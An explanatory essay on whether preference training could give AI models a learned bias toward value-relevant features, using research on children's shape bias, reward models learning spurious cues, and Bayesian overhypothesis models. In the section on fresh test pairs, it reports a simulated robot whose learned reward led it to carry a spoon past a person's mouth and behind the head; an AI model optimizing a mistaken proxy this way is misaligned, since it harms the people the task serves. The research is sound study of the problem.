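# Can training teach models which dimensions of a choice usually carry human values?

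## The question, and the ideas needed to follow it

Companies train AI assistants partly on people's choices. A person picks the better of two answers to the same request, and training moves the model toward answers like the one picked. The choice shows which answer the person preferred but not why, and two answers nearly always differ in several ways. A model that learns the wrong difference will make mistakes when the feature it learned no longer accompanies the one the person cared about. Young children face a similar difficulty with words, since a new name could refer to an object's shape, colour or material. They overcome it partly by learning that objects with the same name usually have the same shape. The open question is whether training could give AI models a comparable expectation about choices, so that they treat some features, such as whether someone is harmed or misled, as the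 ones that usually matter to people.

### One choice and its many explanations

Suppose a user has missed a deadline and asks an assistant for an email to the client. The assistant offers two drafts. One is long and formal, and blames a supplier who had nothing to do with the delay. The other is short and informal, and admits that the user started late. The user picks the short, informal, honest one.

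Each way the drafts differ is a dimension of the choice, or a feature. The user may care about not misleading the client, but may just as well dislike long emails or find formal language stiff with a client of ten years. Mixtures of these motives, including some odd ones, could also explain the choice. Suppose the user's liking for a draft is a weighted sum, with weight *h* on honesty, *s* on shortness and *i* on informality. The chosen draft is ahead on all three, so the choice shows only that *h* + *s* + *i* is greater than zero. The weights (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (−1, 1, 1) all meet that condition. The last set describes a user who would rather blame the supplier but strongly dislikes long, stiff emails.

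A thousand more choices of the same kind would give a very precise estimate of the sum of the weights but no more information about how that sum is divided among them. A different pair would help, such as an honest draft that is long and formal against a misleading one that is short and informal, because that choice depends on *h* − *s* − *i*.

If the user's judgement depends on honesty, then honesty is a value-relevant dimension. Length and formality are stand-ins, meaning that they correlate with honesty in the data but aren't what the user cares about. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) make the same point with mushrooms in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*. A comparison shows which mushroom someone prefers, but not why. A chef who wants flavour and a collector who wants an exotic look may pick the same mushroom for different reasons. Peng, Sun and colleagues therefore propose asking people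 which features mattered.

Choices can't show whether a user values a dimension on which the options never differ. If both drafts in every pair were honest, for example, the user's choices would reveal nothing about honesty. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes between the preferences a dataset can measure, given how its options vary, and the preferences people express in it, which are the features that predict their choices. The user may also have no settled reason for a choice. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), people comparing answers with mixed strengths and weaknesses tend to form a judgement on the spot from whichever dimension is salient.

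### How models learn from comparisons

The standard procedure, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes, begins with a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. Developers fine-tune it on good answers that people have written. They then collect comparisons and use them to train a preference model, also called a reward model, whose job is to score how good an answer is. Finally they adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. (A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, trains on the comparisons without a separate preference model.) The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, in which the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

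P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

where r is the score. Equal scores give 50 percent, and a lead of two points gives about 88 percent. In the email example the preference model has to raise the score of the honest draft above that of the misleading one, and it can do so through any of the three dimensions. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of a course on the subject, stresses how much goes into that one number: honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with the annotator's culture and the interface they used.

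Human comparisons are still used to train models, but they are no longer the only signal. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) discusses them alongside feedback from other AI models, automatic checks of mathematics and code, and written rubrics. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists preference selection among the tasks of the company's paid workers, and describes later training aimed at the values in a written constitution.

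### More data of the same kind

Experiments with simulated robots support the arithmetic in the email example. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) gave a robot arm tasks that required handling the larger of two cubes. Within each task, the larger cube always had the same colour during training, so size and colour fitted the comparisons equally well. The researchers then swapped the colours. A preference model trained on camera images of the pulling task ranked every ordinary test pair correctly, but only 5 percent of the colour-swapped pairs. Guessing would have got half of those right, so the model had learned to rely on colour and did so nearly every time.

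In an easier version, the model received a list of each cube's colour, size and position and trained on two tasks together. Increasing the data from 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task raised accuracy on colour-swapped pairs from 57 to 69 percent for picking up the cube and from 67 to 77 percent for placing it. Part of this modest gain may be due to the design, since the larger cube was red in one task and blue in the other.

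The colour swap is a cue-conflict test, which takes dimensions that agreed during training and makes them disagree to show which one the learner follows. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (2021) applies such a test to both people and neural networks, with shape set against colour. For the emails, the test is the pair already described, which sets honesty against brevity and informality.

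Accuracy on fresh test pairs can't reliably show whether a preference model has learned what people value or something that merely coincides with it, because those pairs usually contain the same coincidences as the training pairs. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained preference models on 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks. In a task where a robot feeds a person with a spoon, the preference model ranked 97.6 percent of held-out pairs correctly, but a robot trained to maximize its score succeeded only 60 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for a robot trained on the true objective. In nearly all the training examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so moving it forward also brought it closer to the mouth. The model learned to reward forward movement, so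 it gave higher scores to carrying the spoon past the mouth and behind the head. The gap was wider on an itch-scratching task, where the success rates were 1 percent and 97 percent.

### Inductive bias and two orders of generalization

Inductive bias is whatever, other than the data, determines which generalization a learner adopts when several fit the data. Learners need it because a finite set of observations does not by itself determine a unique rule, a point that *Does Vision Accelerate Hierarchical Generalization in Neural Language Learners?* (2023) credits to Tom Mitchell's 1980 work. "Bias" is not a criticism here, since a learner without one could not generalize at all.

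An assistant that responds to the email choice by writing shorter drafts has a bias toward length, and one that responds by writing truthful drafts has a bias toward honesty. Both responses are consistent with the choice. Imagine a model that considers just three accounts of the user (honesty alone, length alone, formality alone), each of which predicts the choice equally well. Seeing the choice leaves the model's confidence in each account unchanged, whether it began with a third on each or earlier training had put 80 percent on honesty. With data like these, the bias alone determines which account the model favours, so it matters where the bias comes from. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that the bias of current learning systems can favour a simple, less accurate solution over a complex, accurate one, which is unpromising for learning human values.

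First-order generalization extends one learned category or preference to new instances of it. For example, when the same user misses another deadline next month, the assistant offers a frank email straight away. Second-order generalization uses what many earlier preferences had in common to learn a new one from very few examples. Suppose a model has learned from thousands of people's choices among job references, apologies and product descriptions that it usually mattered whether the text misled someone, and that the number of paragraphs usually did not. A new user then picks the shorter of two adverts for a flat, which is also the only one that mentions the damp. Second-order generalization would lead the model to suspect from this single choice that the user picked the advert because it disclosed the damp. Psychologists call the belief behind such a guess an overhypothesis, a belief about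 what kind of hypothesis is likely to be true. The standard example is children's shape bias, which *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (Feinman and Lake, 2018) describes as the learned expectation that a new name applies to things of the same shape, not the same colour or texture.

The cube experiments weakly suggest that training on more varied tasks can help where more training data alone does not. With camera images, training on picking alone gave 17 percent accuracy on colour-swapped pairs, and adding one other task left that figure unchanged. Training on four tasks, two with a larger red cube and two with a larger blue one, raised it to 53 percent. For pulling, the four tasks raised accuracy from 5 percent to 59. The tasks had size in common but not colour. These scores are averages of three training runs and are still poor, close to guessing. The model also learned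 all the tasks at once instead of being trained on a new one later.

### Three things a "yes" could mean

The most modest claim is that training can bias a model toward certain dimensions at all. There is little doubt that it can, because ordinary preference training does this by accident. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that preference models rely too heavily on length, style and formatting, and links this to patterns in their training data. Such shortcuts were still a problem in October 2026, when *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) proposed weakening them by adding carefully chosen ties to the comparisons. An assistant trained this way might well conclude that the user with the late project wanted an email of a particular length.

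Claiming that the favoured dimensions are the value-relevant ones is a stronger claim. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) distinguishes attributes that determine an answer's quality, such as factuality and relevance, from attributes that merely correlate with people's preferences, such as length and formatting. This distinction is useful, but which attributes fall on each side depends on the user. Although length is only a proxy for quality for many users, it can be what matters most to someone reading on a phone between meetings. A model that expects honesty to matter more than length can therefore be wrong about the person asking, even if it is right about most people. This is a reason to let further choices overturn the model's expectation.

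The most important claim is that the bias carries over to new kinds of choice. A model might learn from emails and adverts that misleading people matters, but fail to apply this when it acts as a software agent and has to report that a test failed. Even if a bias does transfer, the model may not have learned the right dimension, since a bias toward length could transfer just as well. Early results on transfer are mixed, even between similar tasks. Hwang and colleagues trained preference models on three robot tasks and tested them on a task closely related to one of them. A model trained on comparisons alone ranked 55 percent of the new pairs correctly, barely above chance, and the better of two versions that also learned from stated reasons reached 66 percent.

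### A dimension is not a direction

A child with a shape bias who hears the word "dax" for the first time expects daxes to share a shape, but needs to see one to find out which shape. A bias about values has the same limit. In the email example, a bias toward honesty is an expectation that the weight *h* is far from zero. The user's choice has to show whether *h* is positive or negative.

Users can care about the length of a response but disagree about which length is better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that one user may prefer a detailed answer that another finds too verbose. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) also allows for users who want more concise responses and others who want less concise ones. Preferences about formality vary too. When Movva and colleagues compared datasets of human feedback, an informal tone strongly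 improved a response's chances of being preferred on LMArena, a public website where visitors compare chatbots. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations about contested values, an informal tone hurt a response more than any other feature they compared. They also estimate that 18 percent of annotators within a single dataset preferred paragraphs to bulleted lists, against the general trend.

This kind of disagreement extends beyond style to whether an assistant should refuse a request. In HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic built to train helpful and harmless assistants, responses that went along with violent or illegal requests lost about 14 points of predicted win rate. On LMArena, responses that refused a request lost 31 points, often to an alternative with unsafe content. A model could learn from both datasets that refusal matters a great deal without learning whether to refuse.

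So a model could satisfy all three claims without being any more honest. It would quickly recognise that a choice was about misleading someone, but it would learn a swindler's preferences as fast as anyone else's. Misleading someone can also be innocent, as with the email that keeps a surprise party secret. The direction of a preference has to come from the person's own choices or from principles that developers decide on in advance.

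### The proposal to give models human-like biases

In July 2023, a review on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI alignment, proposed a broader version of the idea. Short (2023), *Understanding and Aligning a Human-like Inductive Bias with Cognitive Science*, drew mostly on studies of shape, colour and texture to survey how such biases arise in people and in models. It also collected ways to make a model's biases more human-like, such as altering the training images or training the model on people's written descriptions of a task alongside the task itself. Short hoped that a model with human-like biases in one area would generalize in human-like ways in others, and offered this as an intuition. This hope amounts to the most ambitious form of the carry-over claim, extending from seeing objects to serving human needs.

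Short was also openly unsure how the work would directly help with any alignment problem, and pointed out that people and AI systems have different constraints, so a bias that serves one may not suit the other. The approach has stayed small, and an undated directory entry, *Human inductive biases*, estimates that about four full-time researchers work on it. The entry's rationale is that people somehow learn trust and honesty, so understanding how they do it might let future AI systems learn them too.

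The review also warns against copying all human biases, because some are harmful, prejudiced or discriminatory. Comparison data already pass on milder biases. For example, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists a preference for fluent but wrong answers among the common errors in such data.

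## How children learn that shape matters for names

By about age three, most English-speaking children are good at working out what a new name refers to, partly because of the shape bias. Psychologists have also produced the bias early by teaching a few carefully chosen words to children too young to have it. Their experiments give some idea of what experience a learner needs to draw a general lesson about which dimension matters.

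### The naming task

Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones established the standard test in 1988. An experimenter shows a child an unfamiliar object and gives it an invented name, such as "dax". The child then sees other unfamiliar objects, which match the first in some ways and differ in others, and decides which are also daxes. In a common version, the child chooses from three objects. One matches the dax only in shape, one only in colour and one only in texture, so a child who guesses will pick the shape match a third of the time.

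This is a cue-conflict test because its objects separate properties that often go together, as shape and material do in crayons. Three-year-olds usually extend the name to things of the same shape, even when the size or texture is quite different. In the early studies, they did not favor same-shaped things when the experimenter left out the name and just asked for something that went with the first object.

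The bias also seems to follow the growth of vocabulary. In *Attentional Biases in Artificial Noun Learning Tasks* (Samuelson, 2000), thirteen adults classified 312 nouns that children commonly learn by 30 months. Many of the nouns named solid things that share a shape, and few named substances that share a material. In a test of 58 children aged 17 to 31 months, only those who already knew about 150 nouns reliably extended the names of solid objects by shape. Pereira and Smith (2008) put the threshold somewhat lower, at between 50 and 150 object names. This timing fits the idea that children learn the bias from the nouns they know, but general mental growth could also drive both the bias and vocabulary growth. Telling these explanations apart requires changing which nouns children know.

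### Four steps from single names to a bias

Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002) did this in *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention*, and predicted that the learning would happen in four steps. First, the child connects names with particular objects, such as "ball" with this ball. Second, after meeting several balls and several cups, the child learns that balls are round and cups are cup-shaped, which is a first-order generalization. Third, because balls resemble one another in shape, as do cups and as do spoons, the child makes the second-order generalization that things with the same name probably share a shape. The child can then extend a new name after seeing one example. Fourth, the child learns object names faster as a result.

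Each step makes a prediction that an experimenter can check separately, and the third is the important one for AI models.

The account may assume that the child can already perceive shape as a separate dimension, in which case experience only has to make shape more important. Smith and colleagues leave this open, and mention simulations in which learning categories itself produced separate dimensions. Similarly, training can hardly teach a language model that misleading people usually matters if the model cannot represent whether an email misleads someone, unless the same training also creates that representation.

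### The first experiment: four invented words

Sixteen children took part, all about 17 months old and too young to systematically extend a name to new objects of the same shape. Eight came to the laboratory once a week for seven weeks and learned four invented names, "wif", "zup", "dax" and "lug". Each name belonged to two objects that had the same shape but differed in size, colour and texture. The child, a parent and the experimenter played with each pair for five minutes, and the experimenter named each object at least ten times.

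Halfway through, the experimenter brought out a third object that matched one of the pair in colour and the other in texture, but differed from both in shape. She made sure the child was looking, said it was not a wif (or whichever name applied), and put it away. The other eight children took the tests without any training.

In the eighth week, the experimenter held up one of the training objects, named it, and asked the child to pick another from three new objects. Trained children chose the object with the matching shape 88 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for untrained children, which is close to chance. The trained children had made a first-order generalization, extending a name such as "zup" from two known objects to a new one.

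A week later, the children were tested with names, shapes, colours and textures that were all new. The trained children still chose by shape 70 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the untrained children. Training on four categories had been enough for the children to form an expectation about categories in general.

Parents also filled in a checklist of the words their children said at home. Over eight weeks the trained children gained an average of 41.4 object names, and the untrained children gained 13.8. The two groups did not differ in how many other words they learned. The difference in object names is large for training that used only four made-up words, and its absence for other words suggests that the training did something more specific than make the children talkative. But only the trained children's parents had watched seven weeks of naming games, and they might have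 started playing such games at home or noticed new nouns more readily.

### The second experiment: taking the ingredients apart

In a second experiment, which also tested which parts of the training mattered, all the parents made repeated laboratory visits. Twenty-four children of the same age, in three groups of eight, attended six weekly training sessions. One group repeated the original training. Another played with the same shape-matched pairs, but the experimenter never named them, saying things like "here is one, here is another". The third group learned four names for the same eight objects grouped differently, so that two names went with a colour and two with a texture.

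| Training | New objects in the trained categories | New objects with new names |
|---|---|---|
| Four names, each for a shape | 66% chosen by shape | 65% chosen by shape |
| The same shape-matched pairs, without names | 62% chosen by shape | 32% chosen by shape |
| Four names, two for colours and two for textures | 67% chosen by the trained property | 34% chosen by shape |

All three groups learned their own categories about equally well. Only the children whose categories were consistent, named and based on shape applied what they had learned to new names, while the other two groups guessed.

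The children who had learned colours and textures had plenty of names and could apply them correctly, but no single dimension was common to all four categories, so they had no general lesson to learn. Naming practice alone therefore can't explain the transfer in the first group. A preference model would similarly need sets of choices in which the same dimension keeps mattering while the subject changes.

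The no-name group's results are more surprising. These children had seen four categories organized by shape and had evidently noticed, because when the experimenter first named a familiar object, they extended the name to others of the same shape. They did not do this with new objects. Smith and colleagues conclude that names are crucial to the second-order step. Perhaps a name marks when shape matters, and without one a child may learn only that these particular toys come in matching shapes. Still, results from eight children who heard no names can't show whether names are necessary or whether some other consistent signal would have worked.

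Vocabulary outside the laboratory followed the same pattern. By the fifth weekly session, the children with consistent shape names knew more object names than those who had learned colours and textures, and by the seventh they were also ahead of the no-name group. Again, the groups did not differ reliably in how many other kinds of words they knew. Parents in the two naming groups had heard much the same naming games, so parents imitating the games at home is a less likely explanation than it was in the first experiment.

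The training categories were much clearer than those children ordinarily encounter. Both zups had the same shape and nothing else in common, and the contrast object ruled out colour and texture. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that such clear categories may have sped up the learning. In the robot experiments with larger and smaller cubes, by contrast, size and colour went together within every training task. The child studies are evidence that a learner can generalize from several clear cases to a new ambiguous one, but they don't show whether it could find the right dimension when all its cases are ambiguous in the same way.

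### Can children learn other biases?

If the learning process is general, training should also be able to produce biases toward properties other than shape. Smith and colleagues expected this to work with any property that consistently organized the categories, but they thought the bias would speed up learning outside the laboratory only if real categories were organized the same way.

The best test of a property other than shape is *Beyond the Shape of Things* (Zuniga-Montanez, Kita and colleagues, 2021), which studied function. It followed the earlier procedure with 24 infants aged 17 months. Twelve spent seven weeks learning names that each covered objects with the same function but different shapes and colours. Kivs cut Play-Doh, for example, and daxes picked up flowers with magnets. The experimenter also tried and failed to cut Play-Doh with another object, and explained that it was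 therefore not a kiv. The other twelve infants played freely with the same objects, without hearing the names or seeing what the objects were for.

On entirely new objects with new names, the trained infants chose by function 57.7 percent of the time and the control infants 40.0 percent. The figures for the trained names were almost identical, at 57.4 and 37.9 percent. At each test the experimenter demonstrated what the objects could do, and described the function of the named one, which could have nudged any child toward function. Both groups saw these demonstrations, though, so they can't account for the gap between them. Infants of this age do not normally favour function on their own, which makes the result stronger evidence for learning than an early version of a bias they were about to develop anyway. (Why children otherwise favour shape over function is a separate matter, which bears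 on how a model comes to learn a stand-in.)

The training did not measurably speed up word learning. Infants in the function group went from an average of 56 words to 136, and those in the control group from 45 to 104, but children within each group varied widely and the difference in growth was not statistically significant. Zuniga-Montanez and colleagues suggest that a function bias may have been no more useful than the shape preference that control infants showed without training. Most spoons are both spoon-shaped and used as spoons, so a child with either bias can recognize a new one.

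An attempt to teach children a bias toward material failed. *Statistical regularities in vocabulary guide language acquisition* (Samuelson, 2002) reports experiments in which children who were taught twelve nouns typical of early vocabulary acquired an early shape bias and then learned words faster. Children taught an atypical set of nouns did neither. In Samuelson's 2000 conference paper, apparently an early report of the same work, twenty children visited for nine weeks. Some learned names for solid things that share a shape, including "bucket", "pear" and "ladder", while others learned names for substances, including "glitter", "lotion" and "Jell-O". The Jell-O came in several colours, either in piles or shaped like a teddy bear, and its shape changed as the child ate it.

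By the ninth week, the children taught shape nouns were choosing by shape, while those taught substance nouns had no reliable bias toward material. Another ten children, who came to the laboratory but learned no nouns there, had vocabularies similar to those of the substance group, so the substance nouns had neither helped nor hindered that group.

Zuniga-Montanez and colleagues infer that infants pick up a bias only if their wider experience strongly supports it, and few of the things infants can name are grouped by material. That would explain why training worked for function but not for material, though the two studies also differed in their objects, words and teaching methods. Samuelson suggests that children may develop a material bias the same way they develop a shape bias, but later, once they know enough names for substances. On either view, brief training competes with everything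 the learner has picked up elsewhere. Developers who fine-tune a language model on preferences face a similar problem, because the model has already been trained on a great deal of text.

Children can also learn that the dimensions that matter for a name depend on a cue, such as whether the object has eyes. In a 1991 study, three-year-olds extended the name of a plain object by shape alone. When the same object had eyes, they required both shape and texture to match, which is sensible for animals. According to Smith and colleagues, Jones and Smith produced this second pattern through training in 2002, teaching young children to extend the names of invented objects with eyes by shape and texture together.

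### How much weight the evidence can bear

All these studies are very small. Smith and colleagues trained just sixteen children on named shape categories across both experiments, and a few unusual children could considerably shift an average of eight. Their report also gives the same test statistic for the 70 percent result in the first experiment and the 65 percent result in the second, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. Samuelson, who also found faster vocabulary growth, co-authored the report, so those two findings are not fully independent.

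A study of late talkers suggests that first-order learning does not always lead to second-order learning. In *Late talkers can generalise trained labels by object shape similarities*, Zuniga-Montanez and Krott (2025) randomly assigned fourteen children with delayed vocabularies, aged two and a half to three on average, to shape training or to lessons in real words. The shape-trained children learned to extend the training names by shape, but did not extend unfamiliar names this way. They resembled the no-name group in the earlier experiment, although they had heard the names.

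There is also some doubt about whether the bias itself helps children learn words. In *To Touch or Not to Touch*, a much larger study of 336 children aged 17 to 30 months, those with larger vocabularies paid more attention to shape. But children who chose by shape more often were no better at remembering which name went with which object. That analysis was exploratory, and remembering a name for a few minutes is not the same as building a vocabulary over two months. Still, the finding makes the fourth step less certain than the third.

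The shape bias itself has much broader support than the training does. *Examining the robustness and generalizability of the shape bias* (Abdelrahim and Frank, 2024) presented the first version of a meta-analysis, which statistically pools earlier results. Abdelrahim and Frank have since completed it with 486 measurements from 71 papers on children up to about six and a half. The average effect was moderate and clearly greater than zero, at 0.55 standard deviations above what children would do without a shape bias (95 percent confidence interval 0.36 to 0.74).

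The results varied widely between studies. An estimated 95 percent of the variation reflected real differences between studies rather than chance (I² = 0.95). Some of these differences came from using different objects, instructions and scoring methods. Abdelrahim and Frank found no reliable change with age, although many accounts assume that the bias strengthens as children learn more words. However, only about 12 percent of the data came from children under two, the age at which the training studies suggest the bias forms. Finding no reliable change between two and six is therefore compatible with rapid learning before two.

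They also found signs of publication bias, meaning that researchers and journals may have favoured positive results. Small studies tended to report larger effects, which could be because small studies with disappointing results went unpublished, although differences in method can produce the same pattern. This bias could also have affected how the training experiments were planned. Zuniga-Montanez and colleagues, for example, used effects from earlier papers to decide that 24 infants would be enough. If those effects were inflated, their study had less chance of detecting a real gain in vocabulary than they calculated.

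*Reproducibility and a unifying explanation* (Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues, 2019) gives a more favourable review. It calls the shape bias reliable and robust, and treats differences between laboratories as clues to how the bias works. Several of its authors helped develop the view that the bias comes from learned attention. Both assessments agree that the bias exists and that small changes in a task can alter it. But results vary so much between studies (I² = 0.95) that the pooled data are hard to use to decide between theories, as Abdelrahim and Frank conclude.

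### Learned attention or an idea about kinds

Psychologists disagree about what a child with a shape bias has learned. On the attentional-learning account, which Smith and her colleagues defend, children hear the same name used for things of the same shape so often that hearing a name automatically directs their attention to shape. They needn't have any view about why shape matters. On the conceptual account, children use shape because it is good evidence of what kind of thing an object is. Paul Bloom, a leading defender of this account, argues that shape usually reflects what an object's maker intended it to be.

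An experiment by Bloom, Lori Markson and Gil Diesendruck shows the difference. Four-year-olds who heard a name for a nonsense object extended the name to other objects of the same shape, as usual. Other children first saw the experimenter take the object out of a box moulded to fit it. These children did not extend the name to the box, though it had the same shape. They seem to have understood that a container and its contents can be different kinds of thing even when they look alike.

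Booth and Waxman (2002), in *Word learning is 'smart'*, kept the objects the same and changed what children believed about them. Twenty-four three-year-olds heard a story about an invented object. Half heard it described as a living thing, for example one whose mother and father kissed it goodnight, and half as a tool, for example one that an astronaut had made. The children then saw copies that differed in size, texture or shape, and said whether each had the same name. Those who heard the tool stories accepted 92 percent of the copies with a new texture, compared with 65 percent for those who heard the living-thing stories. In a second experiment, twelve children heard the tool stories about objects with eyes glued on. They still accepted 96 percent of the copies with a new texture, so the story outweighed a cue that normally makes texture matter.

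Booth and Waxman took this as evidence against a "dumb attentional mechanism", a phrase Smith and her colleagues had used in 1996. In *Whose DAM account?* (2003), Smith, Jones and colleagues replied that they had never restricted the account to what children see. Words also direct attention, and a story full of kissing, sleeping and hunger contains many words that children associate with animals. They also pointed out that the experiments showed a change in children's answers but didn't test whether the process behind it was automatic or deliberate. They added that if concepts consist of learned associations, the two sides may be describing the same thing at different levels of detail.

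The reply is fair as far as the stories go, but an account in which any earlier association with any word or feature can redirect attention can fit many results after the fact. Smith and colleagues ask for the rival account to spell out its mechanism, but their own account also needs to predict which associations will direct attention before anyone runs the experiment. They cite a formal model that reproduces the influence of language, which is a step toward that.

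If the shape bias is an association between names and shape, it should be weaker when no name is used. *How Specific is the Shape Bias?* (Diesendruck and Bloom, 2003) found that three-year-olds favoured shape just as much when asked for an object of the same kind as when extending a name. Two-year-olds did the same, and three-year-olds also relied on shape when generalizing properties relevant to an object's category. A later review, *The shape of thought* (Markson, Diesendruck and Bloom, 2008), argues from such findings that the bias appears early and is part of how children understand categories in general.

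These results are hard to reconcile with a bias that only names can trigger. They are easier to reconcile with the training experiments, because a two-year-old already knows many nouns. A 17-month-old may learn from names that an object's shape is a guide to its kind, and an older child may then use that lesson without needing to hear a name. Neither set of experiments tests this combined account directly.

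The disagreement would matter for an AI model with a learned bias. A model that had only learned to associate comparisons with honesty might keep looking for misleading statements when a user was choosing between two short stories, even though an unreliable narrator in a story deceives nobody. A model that had learned why misleading people matters would be more likely to notice that the usual reason was absent. Accuracy on ordinary choices would not distinguish the two models, just as ordinary naming tasks did not settle the argument about children, so a test like the moulded box would be needed.

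Bayesian models also describe the training results formally, without assuming any particular role for attention. In these models, a learner infers an overhypothesis, "things with one name share a shape", from several categories at once.

### Growing up among different objects

In both accounts, experience can affect how much children rely on shape, and psychologists have mostly studied children surrounded by manufactured goods. Cups, books and toothbrushes come in many colours and materials but keep their shape because it serves a purpose. Rocks, leaves and edible roots of the same kind vary more in shape.

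Jara-Ettinger, Levy and colleagues (2022), in *The origins of the shape bias*, compared children in Boston with children of the Tsimane', an indigenous people of small-scale farmers in the Bolivian Amazon who have less contact with industrial markets. The idea came from a day of trial runs, when the Tsimane' interpreters understood the naming task but didn't see why the object with the same shape had to be the right answer.

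In the main comparison, each child saw one named object and made one choice. Of 30 American children, 60 percent picked the shape match, 33 percent the material match and 7 percent the colour match. Among 37 Tsimane' children, the figures were 32, 43 and 24 percent. These near-equal percentages could mean the Tsimane' children were guessing, so the researchers ran two more tests that included an object that shared nothing with the named one. Only 7 percent of children chose it in one test and 10 percent in the other, far below the third expected from guessing. The children understood the task and were extending the name on some basis, but not consistently by shape.

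Adults differed in the same direction: about 69 percent of Americans chose by shape, compared with 46 and 41 percent in two Tsimane' groups. The comparison between the children is cleaner, because the American adults saw photographs online while the Tsimane' adults did the task in person with real objects.

The Tsimane' use canoes, machetes and cooking pots, and presumably name them much as anyone else would. So Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe a difference in how readily people rely on shape alone when objects are unfamiliar. The wording of the task may also have encouraged choices by material. The researchers used a Tsimane' word for "one" to signal that the new name referred to a whole object, but some speakers also accept that word with substances.

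The study can't separate the effects of the objects around people from those of the words in their language or the things they habitually talk about. Abdelrahim and Frank's pooled data don't help much, since 405 of the 486 measurements came from English and only three from Tsimane'. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues propose testing whether children within Tsimane' communities who know and talk about different things also differ in how much they rely on shape.

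## The mathematics of learning which dimension matters

Seventeen-month-olds learned from eight toys in four named pairs that objects with the same name tend to have the same shape, an expectation called the shape bias. A hierarchical Bayesian model, which learns about particular cases and what they have in common at the same time, can explain how they learned a general rule from so little evidence. Psychologists have used one to describe the shape bias, and a similar model can describe how a learner might use past choices to work out which dimension explains a new choice.

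### Bags of marbles

The philosopher Nelson Goodman explained overhypotheses in 1955 with an example about marbles. Someone empties several bags from a stack and finds that some hold only black marbles and others only white ones. She then draws a black marble from another bag in the stack. One marble is normally weak evidence about the rest of a bag, but here she can reasonably conclude that all the marbles in the bag are black. Her overhypothesis is that each bag in the stack holds marbles of one colour.

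Lucas's university lecture *Overhypotheses* (2022) gives a version that isolates what the learner has learned. Suppose a learner draws two marbles from each of five bags and gets green-green, blue-blue, blue-blue, red-red and yellow-yellow. If a sixth bag then yields a red marble, the next one is probably red too. If the pairs had instead been green-blue, blue-blue, blue-red, red-yellow and yellow-green, a red marble from the sixth bag would be a poor guide to the next. Both sets contain the same ten marbles, so the difference comes from how the colours are spread among the bags.

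### The levels of the model

Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, turned this reasoning into mathematics. The lowest level of their model holds the observed counts. For example, drawing four black marbles and one white one from bag 7 gives y₇ = [4, 1]. The next level up is θ, the true colour distribution of each bag, which the learner has to infer from the counts. If 60 percent of the marbles in bag 7 are black, then θ₇ = [0.6, 0.4].

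Two parameters at the next level describe the whole stack. β is the average colour mix across all the bags, and α is how mixed the individual bags tend to be. When α is small, nearly every bag has a single colour, and β gives the share of bags of each colour. When α is large, every bag contains roughly the mix in β. A stack of all-black and all-white bags in equal numbers therefore has the same β as a stack of evenly mixed bags, but a much smaller α. Each setting of α and β is an overhypothesis. In symbols, the model is

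α ~ Exponential, with mean λ

β ~ Dirichlet(1)

θᵢ ~ Dirichlet(αβ)

yᵢ ~ Multinomial(θᵢ),

where "~" means "has the distribution". The last line means that each marble comes independently from its bag, with the probabilities in θᵢ. A Dirichlet distribution is a standard distribution over proportions, and Dirichlet(1) makes every overall colour mix equally likely. The exponential distribution mildly favours small values of α. Its mean, λ, has to come from outside the model. Kemp and colleagues set it to 1, and report that the general pattern of predictions depends little on this number.

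### What one black marble shows

With two colours, let β stand for the average share of black marbles and θ for the share in one particular bag. Before anyone draws from the bag, the probability density of θ is proportional to

θ^(αβ − 1) × (1 − θ)^(α(1 − β) − 1).

A bag yields a black marble with probability θ, so after one black draw, Bayes' rule multiplies this density by θ. That raises the first exponent by one and leaves the second alone. A density of this form with exponents a − 1 and b − 1 has a mean of a/(a + b). Here a is now αβ + 1 and b is still α(1 − β), so the probability that the next marble is black is

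(αβ + 1) / (α + 1).

The learner's earlier experience thus acts like α imaginary marbles, αβ of them black, added to the real one. If β is 0.5 and α is 10, the predicted probability of black is only 0.55. At α = 1 it is 0.75. At α = 0.02, the imaginary marbles together count as a fiftieth of a marble, and the probability is about 0.99.

The values 0.75 and 0.99 match a comparison that Kemp and colleagues made. They gave two models the same evidence, ten all-black bags and ten all-white bags, followed by one black marble from a new bag. One model kept α and β fixed at their starting averages of 1 and 0.5. It predicted that 75 percent of the new bag was black, and would have done so whatever the earlier bags contained. The other model learned α and β from the earlier bags and predicted 99 percent. (It averaged over many possible values of α, so 0.02 is a representative figure, not its exact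 estimate.)

People reason similarly. In a 1983 study by Richard Nisbett and colleagues, participants imagined meeting one member of an island tribe, who was brown-skinned and obese. They concluded that most of the tribe had brown skin, but gave a much lower estimate for obesity. Many explained that members of a tribe share a skin colour but vary in weight. Kemp and colleagues reproduced this result by giving their model data on 20 earlier tribes, each with a uniform skin colour but with obesity rates of between 10 and 40 percent. An α of about 14 and a β of 0.25 give that spread of rates. With those values, the formula gives an estimated obesity rate of 30 percent for the new tribe after one obese member, and the estimate rises above half only after eight obese members in a row.

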